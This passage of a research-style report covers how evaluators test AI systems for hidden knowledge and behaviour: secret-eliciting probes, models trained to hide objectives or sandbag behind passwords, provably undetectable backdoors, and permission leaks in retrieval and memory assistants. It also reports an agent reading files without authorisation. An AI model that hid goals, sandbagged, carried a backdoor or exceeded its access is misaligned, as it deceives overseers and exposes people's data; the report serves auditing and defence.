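The white-box probes had a different problem. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activity at that moment may then contain no trace of the secret. When the secret-word models were giving ordinary hints, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. Logit-lens readings from the original model, which had no secret, lowered the figure to 19%, because irrelevant words misled the auditor. So the readings from the secret-word models did contain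 information about the secret, provided the model was using it.

The table is therefore poor evidence that white-box probes are weaker in general. It covers small auditors, which may cope badly with long lists of features, and secrets instilled by a single round of fine-tuning. The results also depend on the training data. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret all over the models' activity and made the white-box probes look unrealistically good on the secret word. They trained the final versions on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text.

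The term "black-box" also understates the access needed here, because writing the user's turn requires control over parts of the conversation that many commercial services do not open to customers. Developers who know about these probes can also train against them, which is harder to do with probes they haven't seen.

Evaluators can avoid artificial secrets by using models that somebody else has trained to withhold information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models, and tries both starting the model's answer for it and giving it sample conversations.

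### Looking for a behaviour instead of a word

An auditor can name a gender or a secret word in a single guess, but many real audits look for a tendency that appears only in some situations, and the auditor has to work out what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this kind of audit. They trained the models on 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, using every combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess it.

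The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the model, usually had one extra tool, and ended by making ten predictions. An audit succeeded if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the auditing agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting the agent start the model's answers or have the model write the user's turn changed almost nothing, because the agent used these tools badly. It often started answers with words the model would probably have written anyway. When a second language model generated varied inputs for the same tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The most successful method had the model continue plain text with no chat format. A low success rate in this experiment can therefore reflect an auditor's poor use of a tool that works.

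White-box tools did worse than these overall, though they sometimes supplied the decisive clue. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the models discovered this in 1 run of 16. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, features about regulation led it to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8.

Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers an initial 50% chance that the behaviour is present only to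 44%, even if the auditor never raises a false alarm. Nobody knows which kind of training better resembles the way a problem would arise by accident.

A positive control also has to show its stated behaviour clearly, because an auditor who finds nothing in a model that barely shows it may have missed very little. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven AuditBench models, selected by how clearly each showed its stated behaviour compared with the original model. These were smaller versions than the ones in the main AuditBench results.

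### Reading a hidden objective from internal activity

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave teams of people a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it was trained. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

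Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found the objective. When automated agents later repeated the audit, their success depended on access to the training data, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder trained on it. Outside auditors seldom have this access, and a hidden objective may not come from any document that a search could find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to read the objective from the model's activity instead. They trained two copies of the model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into a short written description and the other to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. They judged each description by how closely the reconstruction matched the original numbers.

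Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal activity found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading that activity. The descriptions clearly help, but even at the 15% rate, an agent misses the objective in 85% of audits. If an evaluator initially estimates a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, an audit that finds nothing lowers that estimate only to 46%.

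The descriptions can be false because the training rewards only good reconstruction. One quoted a remark about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. The descriptions also depend on the layer. Those of activity just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through named individual quirks but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who had picked only the later layer could therefore have reported the chocolate quirk without finding the model's objective.

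The describing program starts as a copy of the audited model, so it may produce a fact from its own weights rather than from the activity it is reading. This matters less than it seems for a test of absence, because the extra training contained nothing about the Oxford paper. In either case, a description that names the paper shows that the original weights held the information.

### A secret number in the system prompt

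Companies also put secrets in system prompts, which a model can access without being trained on them. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it. None of the researchers' 160 direct requests produced the number.

They then gave the models unrelated, harmless tasks and tried to infer the number from the answers. They did this by putting numbers of their own choosing into the same public models and training small decoders to recognise how the answers varied with the number. The best version of this method recovered all four digits of a four-digit number 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. With GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than chance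 on numbers of four digits or more.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models avoid the number they have to protect, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern. A longer, stricter confidentiality policy made the number easier to guess. Under a one-line instruction, a decoder correctly guessed about 5% of the digits Claude Opus 4.6 was protecting, below the 10% expected by chance. Under a detailed policy, it correctly guessed 64%. Stories can show similar avoidance. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

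Neither a filter that searches answers for the number nor a judge reading for hints would find anything in any of this. The attack works only if the decoder is given the number of digits and the system prompt singles out the number as something to protect. Under those conditions, 160 clean refusals are good evidence that the model won't reveal the number when asked directly, but very little evidence that it doesn't leak the number in everything else it writes.

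In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small open model whose prompt contained either one of four PINs or no password. They had the model write a list of random numbers, then used its weights to calculate how probable the list was under each of the five prompts. From a single list, they identified the correct prompt 77% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Including the no-password prompt lets a tester measure false alarms as well as misses.

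### Password-locked models

When evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, the claim to check is that a model cannot do something. That claim can be wrong if the model sandbags, meaning that it hides an ability during testing. Researchers imitate sandbagging with password-locked models, which perform well only when the input contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models on a strong model's answers to problems with the password and a weak model's answers to problems without it. Most of the problems without it contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond to the right one.

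The researchers can enter the password to measure the model's full ability, then see how much of that ability a tester can bring out without the password.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared two locked models and three clean ones. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and readings of internal activity, then 80 more in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows the second team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

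| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In the first stage, the team suspected every clean model and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. Cedar had learned to imitate a smaller model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked like honest errors.

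Retraining was much better at bringing out the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. A single correct worked example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both locked models, though the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers established that result afterwards. The same training sometimes improved the clean models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model can do a task may not need to know whether it was holding back, because if one example is enough to produce the ability, the claim that the model lacks it is of little practical use.

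Password locks may be unusually easy to undo. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which sandbags for its own reasons could respond differently.

### Secrets found in clean models

All three clean models in the first stage came under suspicion, and two were still suspected at the end. The first team had designed these models to mislead, so the rate is less alarming than it would be for typical models. Baobab overused double negatives, which is known to set off lie-detecting probes. Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed to underperform for its size.

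The other experiments give less evidence about false alarms than their success rates might suggest. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor knew that a secret existed and had to make a guess, so it would have named a word or a gender for a clean model too. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, found that steering models towards honesty, by altering their activity, often made them admit to faults they did not have. The agent then followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

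For a more direct check, Kane and colleagues trained five models that each misbehaved in one way, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each had a matching control without the hidden behaviour. Of the ten probes they used, five supplied the start of the model's answer and five gave the model a different persona. The probes produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the misbehaving models and the controls. Almost any model may finish a flattering or careless answer if a tester writes the opening.

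This does not undermine the 97.7% that Cywiński and colleagues got for the user's gender, because their figure averages the results for a model that had learned the user was female and one that had learned the user was male. A probe that always drew out the same answer would score 50%. When a probe draws out a correct, specific fact that the model could not have guessed, that is good evidence that the model knows it. Flattery is weak evidence of a hidden tendency to flatter, unless a clean model flatters less under the same probe.

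Kane and colleagues could tell each model with a hidden behaviour from its paired control by briefly retraining both on open examples of the suspected behaviour, with most of the weights frozen. When only 5% of the weights could change, each model with the hidden behaviour took it up more strongly than its control. When all the weights could change, the controls learned it too and the difference largely disappeared. The tester does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must suspect the right behaviour and have something to compare the model with. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

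Evaluators have a rough figure for false alarms from descriptions of a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched these descriptions for signs that a model was treating its situation as a test. Anthropic reports that they found such signs in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a sample of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing tests.

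When few models have secrets, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a probe flags 95% of those and 4% of the others. It will flag about 9 or 10 models that have a hidden objective and 40 that don't, so only about a fifth of the flags are right. Auditors who tire of false alarms will demand stronger evidence before they report anything, and will then miss more of the real cases. A published detection rate is hard to use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

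### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Better probes may not always help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide some behaviours from every efficient test, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

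Let T be a test that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The hidden behaviour is undetectable if, for every efficient T,

|Pr[T(model with the behaviour) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power as the key gets longer. The first probability is the detection rate s and the second is the false-alarm rate, call it f. After an empty search, the chance that the behaviour is present is

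(1 − s)q / ((1 − s)q + (1 − f)(1 − q))

If s and f are equal, this is just q. Passing such a test tells the bank nothing that it did not already believe.

The first construction hides the behaviour from black-box tests and works for any classifier, meaning any program that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the program so that its answer changes when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The bank could send it applications for years without one containing a valid signature by accident. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A tester who can read the program might still notice the signature check.

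The second construction also hides the behaviour from white-box tests, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training does not change. The trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. For one type of network, telling the rigged numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers use the same problems to design codes meant to withstand quantum computers. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group inside a large random network, which is known as the planted clique problem. Nobody has proved that either kind of problem is hard.

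Retraining does not always work. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged. A test that tries to recover hidden knowledge by fine-tuning would then recover nothing, though a tester ought to be suspicious of a model that cannot learn anything.

These proofs concern how classifiers react to special inputs, and the white-box ones cover networks far simpler than a language model, whose weights all change during training. They do not show that anyone could store a long document in a language model where no white-box test would find it.

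*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. If an attacker plants a trigger only through the labels on training examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and learn to recognise the trigger too. But an auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a trigger is unlikely to have a collection of inputs that set it off. The result covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether one exists, and it leaves out attackers who write the key into the weights directly or rig the random numbers.

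Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The bank could require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure, but it would also have to supply the random numbers itself or verify where they came from. If the company chooses both the procedure and the random numbers, a correct record of the training does not rule out a planted behaviour.

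## Testing workplace assistants that search documents under access permissions

A company that gives its staff an AI assistant claims that only people with permission to read a file, such as the salary file, will learn what it contains. The salary file is still in the document store, because the payroll department needs it. This claim is in one way easier to test than a claim about a model's weights, because the tester can add or remove a file and know for certain whether it is in the store. But the claim covers every pairing of an employee with a file, and a file's contents can leak at many points between the question and the answer.

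### One question from login to log

Suppose Omar, an intern, asks the assistant what the company pays its senior engineers. The answer is in a file that only payroll staff may open.

The system first has to establish who is asking. If it mistakes Omar for someone in payroll, every later check will pass. Arceo and Narsing point out in *Securing the Agent* (2026) that an assistant may also call search tools under its own account, which can often read far more than Omar can. A tester therefore has to observe which account reaches the document store, and also try expired and malformed credentials. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of a commercial property-management database, tests whether the system "fails closed", meaning that it refuses requests when something goes wrong. In three of the checks, the system returned an unexpected error code but still refused the request.

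Next, the search software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for passages with similar numbers. This comparison doesn't take permissions into account, and the salary file is probably the best match in the store. When Arceo and Narsing ran searches without permission checks, 98% to 100% of questions aimed at another department's documents brought back at least one forbidden passage. The tester needs a record of every passage the search fetched, including any that a filter later dropped. The search index needs protection too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, describe attacks that turn the stored numbers back into readable text.

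The software then compares Omar's permissions with those recorded for each passage, but the record may be missing. Liu and colleagues tested this in a small experiment where 12.5% of the permission labels were missing and the system let unlabelled documents through. Models again copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. The record may also be out of date, because a search index often keeps its own copy of the permissions. A test should include unlabelled files and a file that Omar lost access to a minute ago.

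The remaining passages go into the model's input, and the tester should save that input exactly as the model receives it. If it contains the salary passage, someone can probably extract it. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six extraction attacks on document stores that included Enron emails. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, one attack extracted 88.3% of the maximum possible in 200 questions. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack extracted 6.8%, but another extracted 64.4%. A failed attack at this stage is therefore weak evidence that the passage can't be extracted.

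An input without the forbidden text is much better evidence. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember earlier conversations, reports no forbidden items in 200,000 complete model inputs. Unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of inputs, so there were many to keep out. The tests also caught all 71 versions of the software that the researchers had deliberately broken, which is a good positive control.

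Even when the input is clean, testers need to check the answer for protected facts as well as copied wording. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blanks out short runs of text matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of 20 tokens or more, but an attacker still recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts from one small model with a single question, and 48.3% with three questions, each adapted to the last reply. Testers also need to note who can read the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes systems that check permissions when they fetch a document but not when they post the answer. If a payroll manager asks such a system about salaries in a channel that Omar reads, Omar learns them too.

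Assistants usually list their sources, and a title such as "Senior engineers: proposed pay cut" reveals a good deal even without the document's text. The number of results can also reveal information. If the search always fetches ten passages and a filter then removes the forbidden ones, a user who sees ten results for most questions but six for one might conclude that four others exist.

Finally, the question, the passages and the answer may all go into logs and caches. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no malicious prompt extracted another department's data, but that the defences succeeded only 92% of the time across 55 attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, including the shared logs and the database credentials. A tester using only the chat window would have missed these failures. *Systematization of Knowledge*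 (2025) describes how researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries through a feature meant to make a shared service more efficient.

### Checks after the search and checks inside the database

A system can search everything and then drop the passages the user isn't allowed to read, or it can have the database search only the permitted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that checking permissions after the search is far riskier than checking them before, citing figures from two other papers.

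The first figure, which Arceo and Narsing credit to Namboothiri, is that filtering after the search "exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". When Arceo and Narsing tested this kind of filtering themselves, no forbidden passage got past the filter. The 86.1% therefore most likely counts passages that the search fetched before the filter ran, rather than text that users saw. Namboothiri calls fetching such passages "semantic overfetch", and argues that permissions should determine which passages the search considers.

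A rate of this kind also depends heavily on the test. If a third of the passages in a store are forbidden to a user, and each search fetches five passages at random, 87% of searches will fetch at least one forbidden passage. These fetches are not disclosures to the user, but they still matter because a passage can reach a log, or a second model that reorders the results, before the filter removes it.

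Filtering after the search also lets forbidden passages take up places that permitted ones could have filled. Arceo and Narsing found that the share of relevant permitted passages returned fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. These figures are suspiciously regular, since each share is exactly 100 divided by the number of passages. A test that returns at most five passages would produce this pattern if the number of relevant passages grew with the store, so the scoring may account for part of the fall. The loss also depends on how many of the available places forbidden documents take up. In the experiments on assistants' memory, filtering after the search lost nothing, because each search fetched 20 items and there were only eight distracting ones.

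The survey's second figure, that enforcing permissions inside the database cut leakage from 0.2% to zero, comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026). The paper compared two simulated systems holding 50,000 documents that belonged to 20 customers. One system searched first and then filtered by permission in separate application code, which deliberately included the sort of bugs that occur in practice. The other searched and filtered in a single database query. The first leaked twice in 1,000 queries and the second did not leak at all.

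Those counts show very little. A system with a true leak rate of 0.2% gets through 1,000 independent queries without a leak with probability

(1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 13.5%

By the rule of three, finding zero leaks is compatible with a leak rate of up to 0.3%, which is higher than the first system's 0.2%. If both systems leaked equally often, both of the observed leaks would come from the first system about a quarter of the time. And the 0.2% reflects how often the simulated bugs took effect, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems leak.

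The case for the second design therefore rests on how it works. If the database never returns a forbidden row, the wording of the question doesn't matter. But Budigi and Sirigiri's example doesn't fully guarantee this. They write that nobody can forget the filter, yet in the query they print, the programmer has to type it, and one who leaves it out gets every customer's documents. True row-level security attaches the rule to the table, and the database adds it to every query, with some exceptions. PostgreSQL, which they used, exempts superusers, so an assistant that connects through a superuser's account can read everything.

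A tester can check such a mechanism directly by leaving out the condition, connecting through each account the assistant uses, and adding a new table to see whether a rule is applied to it. A dozen such checks are more useful than another 1,000 ordinary questions.

Arceo and Narsing's main experiment shows again why counting leaks is not enough. They put 300 documents from three invented departments into a store and asked 300 questions that sought another department's documents, plus 90 that tried to get the system to ignore its restrictions. With permission checks, nothing leaked, whether the checks depended on software on the user's side or ran on the company's server. But a user who tampers with their own software can skip the user-side check and get everything. The researchers also used a simple stand-in for the login system, so the result assumes that the system identified each user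 correctly.

### Noninterference and paired tests

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that covers all of these routes at once. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be the full history of everyone's actions, and purge(w) the same history without the first group's actions. Noninterference requires that, for every history w and every user u in the second group,

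out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w))

where out is what the system shows to u.

For document search, the action to purge is saving a file that u may not read. Let D be the document store, D_u the part of it that u may read, and view(u, q, D) everything that u can observe after asking question q. The requirement becomes

view(u, q, D) = view(u, q, D_u)

for every user, question and store. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the two sides need only have the same probabilities, not identical words.

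This suggests a paired test:

1. Ask Omar's question, from Omar's account, with the salary file in the store. Record the answer, the citations, the titles, the number of results and the response time.
2. Remove the file, rebuild the index, clear the caches and ask again.
3. Repeat both steps many times in random order, and look for any difference.

The store without the file serves as a reference model and takes almost no work to create. Comparing against it also avoids counting permitted inferences as leaks. If Omar can work out the salaries from a budget and a staff list that he may read, the assistant can do so with or without the file, and the test correctly shows no difference.

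As a positive control, the tester needs to run the same test from a payroll manager's account, where removing the file should change the answer. Comparing two batches of runs with the document store unchanged shows how much the results vary by chance. The tester can also swap the file for one with different salaries. If Omar's results change when the file is removed but not when its figures change, the system reveals that the file exists but not what it contains.

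Some signs that a forbidden file exists are easy to overlook. The reply "You don't have access to that" reveals more than "I found nothing" because it suggests the file is there. Keyword search often gives more weight to words that are rare across all stored documents, so a forbidden file can change how permitted files are ranked even if it never appears in the results.

Random variation makes the answers harder to compare. Suppose a hint of planned redundancies appears in 6 of 20 answers when the forbidden file is in the store and in none of 20 when it is not. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, but a tester who compares 50 features of the output should expect about one such result by chance. It is better to compare the model's inputs first. If they are identical in both conditions, the file cannot have influenced the answers through the model, and the tester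 needs no statistics to rule out that route.

Response times are noisier still. In Arceo and Narsing's experiments, filtering after the search took up to about 3 milliseconds, while a full answer took several seconds. If full response times have a standard deviation of one second, a tester needs about 1.7 million runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-millisecond difference. If the tester times only the search, with a standard deviation of perhaps 6 milliseconds, about 60 runs per condition are enough. Omar has only the chat window, so a delay this small would be of little use to him. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing attacks from their guarantee.

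Strict noninterference is also more than many companies want. An employee who needs a restricted file may be better off seeing a notice that it exists and a button to request access. The company must then decide which titles may appear in such notices, and the tester checks that restricted files don't change the assistant's answers in any other way.

### Planted markers and tests of document presence

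Removing real files from a working system is often impractical, so a tester can add invented ones, called marker documents. Each contains something that appears nowhere else, such as a random number or the budget of a fictitious project. The tester puts a marker in each area with its own permissions, asks about it from various accounts, and searches the answers, logs and caches for it. Since nobody can guess a long random number, finding one in the wrong place is nearly conclusive evidence of a leak. The account that is allowed to read the marker serves as the positive control.

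Liu and colleagues describe planted documents mainly as a way for owners to detect that someone else's system has used their files, but they can also be used to test permissions. A model may paraphrase the marker or leave out its number, so the marker should also contain a distinctive fact that survives rewording. A more serious weakness is that the tester will probably give the marker document the correct permissions, while some real files have the wrong ones, such as those a departed employee shared with everyone years ago. A test that finds no leaked markers doesn't show whether the assistant would reveal those files.

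Sometimes the existence of a document is the secret, as with a disciplinary file on a named employee. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) extends membership inference from training data to the document store, where the aim is to find out whether the store contains a particular item. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, including comparing the system's output with the suspected document and asking questions that the system could answer well only if it had the document.

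Unlike an outsider using these methods, a tester who planted or removed a document knows whether it is there. The tester can put half of a set of forbidden documents in the store and measure how often the methods correctly identify which documents are present. Under noninterference, the methods can do no better than chance. A score near chance is reassuring only if the same methods work well from an account that is allowed to read the documents.

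### Models trained to respect permissions

Document permissions help little when different readers are allowed to see different parts of the same document. A hospital record may hold a diagnosis that the accountant should not see and a bill that the accountant needs. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model the whole record and try to control what it reveals.

They found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its internal activity in a small number of consistent directions. PERMIT learns these directions and adjusts the activity along them while the model answers:

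z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z)

Here h is the list of numbers in one layer, and R picks out the few directions related to permissions. The term z̃ is a version of z corrected for this user's permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. The model's weights stay the same. The system needs the user's correct permission level, as it does with removable modules that a company switches on for some users.

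Sun and colleagues tested it on medical documents with four roles, each with four permission levels. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed forbidden information and a score out of 100 for how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama: permitted facts | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen: permitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 85.3 | 97.0% | 77.3 |
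| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 83.2 | 42.2% | 53.8 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 61.6 | 17.7% | 61.7 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 82.8 | 2.5% | 80.4 |

The first row is a positive control, showing that the questions draw out forbidden facts when nothing stops them. The scores for permitted facts matter just as much. ControlNet also withheld a lot from people who were entitled to an answer, which makes its 1.0% less impressive.

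PERMIT is a clear improvement on writing the rules into the prompt, but the information it suppresses is still in the model's input. When users tried to talk the Llama model out of its restrictions, PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. Even at 1%, a user who keeps trying may well succeed. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as a supplement to ordinary access control, which seems right. Where a company can split the record into separate fields, keeping the diagnosis out of the input is safer.

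### What went wrong with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows users only company data they already have permission to view. Three kinds of problem reported in 2026 require quite different tests.

In February, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite company rules meant to prevent this. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that the fault affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, and that Microsoft said it had addressed the problem. Users could already read these emails, so the fault did not in itself show them to anyone new, but the claim that Copilot would not summarise labelled emails was false. A tester who had put labelled marker emails only in the inbox could have missed the fault. Dijkstra described this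 difficulty, in which a sample misses a whole class of cases, and the remedy is to put a marker in every kind of folder.

News of a flaw called SearchLeak came out in June. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it could have let an attacker steal sensitive Copilot data with one click. An attack of this kind generally needs a legitimate user to click on something, and can then misuse that user's access. The permission checks may all pass because the user is allowed to read the data, but the data ends up with someone else. Comparing Omar's view with and without the salary file would not reveal this, so the tester also has to watch where data leaves the system.

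The third problem is oversharing, where employees have access to files that nobody meant them to see. It can happen without a bug or an attacker. John's article is about a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. The sketch is fictional, but many employees do have this kind of access because companies open entire sites to all staff, create public links and leave old group memberships unchecked for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

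Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity has an interest in the problem because it sells products that monitor such agents, but Bargury's explanation is plausible. Companies relied on the effort of searching to keep curious people away from badly protected files, and an AI agent can search without tiring. The assistant makes people much more likely to use the permissions they already have, without giving them new ones.

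### Enforcing a policy and having the right policy

Every test of permissions needs a source of correct answers. If the tester takes them from the recorded permissions, showing an overshared file counts as a success because the record allows everyone to read it. An assistant that showed the restructuring file would pass such a test. It would also pass a paired test, because the file is not forbidden under the recorded permissions. Moving the check into the database would not help, since the database would enforce the same wrong permission.

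To find oversharing, the tester has to ask the people responsible for the files who should see their contents. The head of personnel, for example, can say who should know about redundancies, whatever the permissions allow. The tester then asks the assistant about redundancies from several ordinary employees' accounts, shows the answers to the personnel department, and traces each mistake to the setting that caused it.

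Checking files at random is a poor substitute for questioning the assistant. If 200 of the 200,000 files open to all staff are sensitive, a random check of 300 files has a 74% chance of finding none of them. A well-chosen question may bring one up at once, so the assistant that prompted the audit is also useful for carrying it out.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues against letting the model judge who should see what, an option some designers have considered. It puts a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies rules written by an accountable person and never reads the user's request. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also keeps the decision outside the model, but lets AI help people write and review the rules. Both approaches make enforcement easier to test, because the same user and file always give the same result under the same rules. Neither can correct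 a mistaken rule, such as one that gives the whole company access to a confidential restructuring file.

Fixed rules are also hard to write when permission depends on the task. An agent's account may be able to open a personnel file that the agent should read only after a manager has approved the request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents check such conditions before they open a file. On 12 tasks of this type, GPT-6.2 Astra read files without authorisation 13.9% of the time, and a general checklist reduced this to zero. With so few tasks, the improvement could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Evaluators have to check what the agent opened as well as what it said, because an agent can read the file, discover that it needed approval, and then give an answer that reveals nothing.

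## Testing assistants with long-term memory for deletion and disclosure

A workplace assistant searches files that people wrote and saved, while many personal assistants also write their own records of what a user tells them. Developers may claim that these assistants forget what a user asks them to forget, or that they won't pass what they remember to the wrong person.

### How one remark becomes several records

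Suppose a user tells her assistant that she has epilepsy. The assistant may keep the conversation word for word, and a language model may mention the epilepsy in a summary of the day. Other software may add "has epilepsy" to a profile of the user and link that entry to her neurologist and her driving licence. Designs differ in which of these records they keep. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three published designs. MemoryBank stores every message along with daily summaries, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as short narratives, and LightMem merges its summaries and drops the original text.

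The summary, profile entry and links made from a user's message remain after she deletes it, unless the software recorded where each came from. Some systems cannot delete at all. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) reports the results of 385 difficult deletion and updating tests on several systems. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word, failed them all. Systems that used no language model passed at most 5% of the cases in which the same identifier appeared in different forms, such as with different spacing. Having a language model interpret each request raised the overall pass rate above 90%. Yang built one of the systems tested, but a competing system improved about as much.

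*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often deleted information can be recovered from an assistant when a summary still contains it. The researchers told an assistant an invented code, let the software copy the messages into a summary, and deleted the original message. A matching assistant went through the same steps but never received the code. One direct question recovered the code from the first assistant in 136 of 200 cases and from the second in none. The question recovered none of the 50 codes whose parts were spread over separate records, but 91% of the other 150. The researchers left the copy there on purpose, so these figures don't show how often real assistants leave one.

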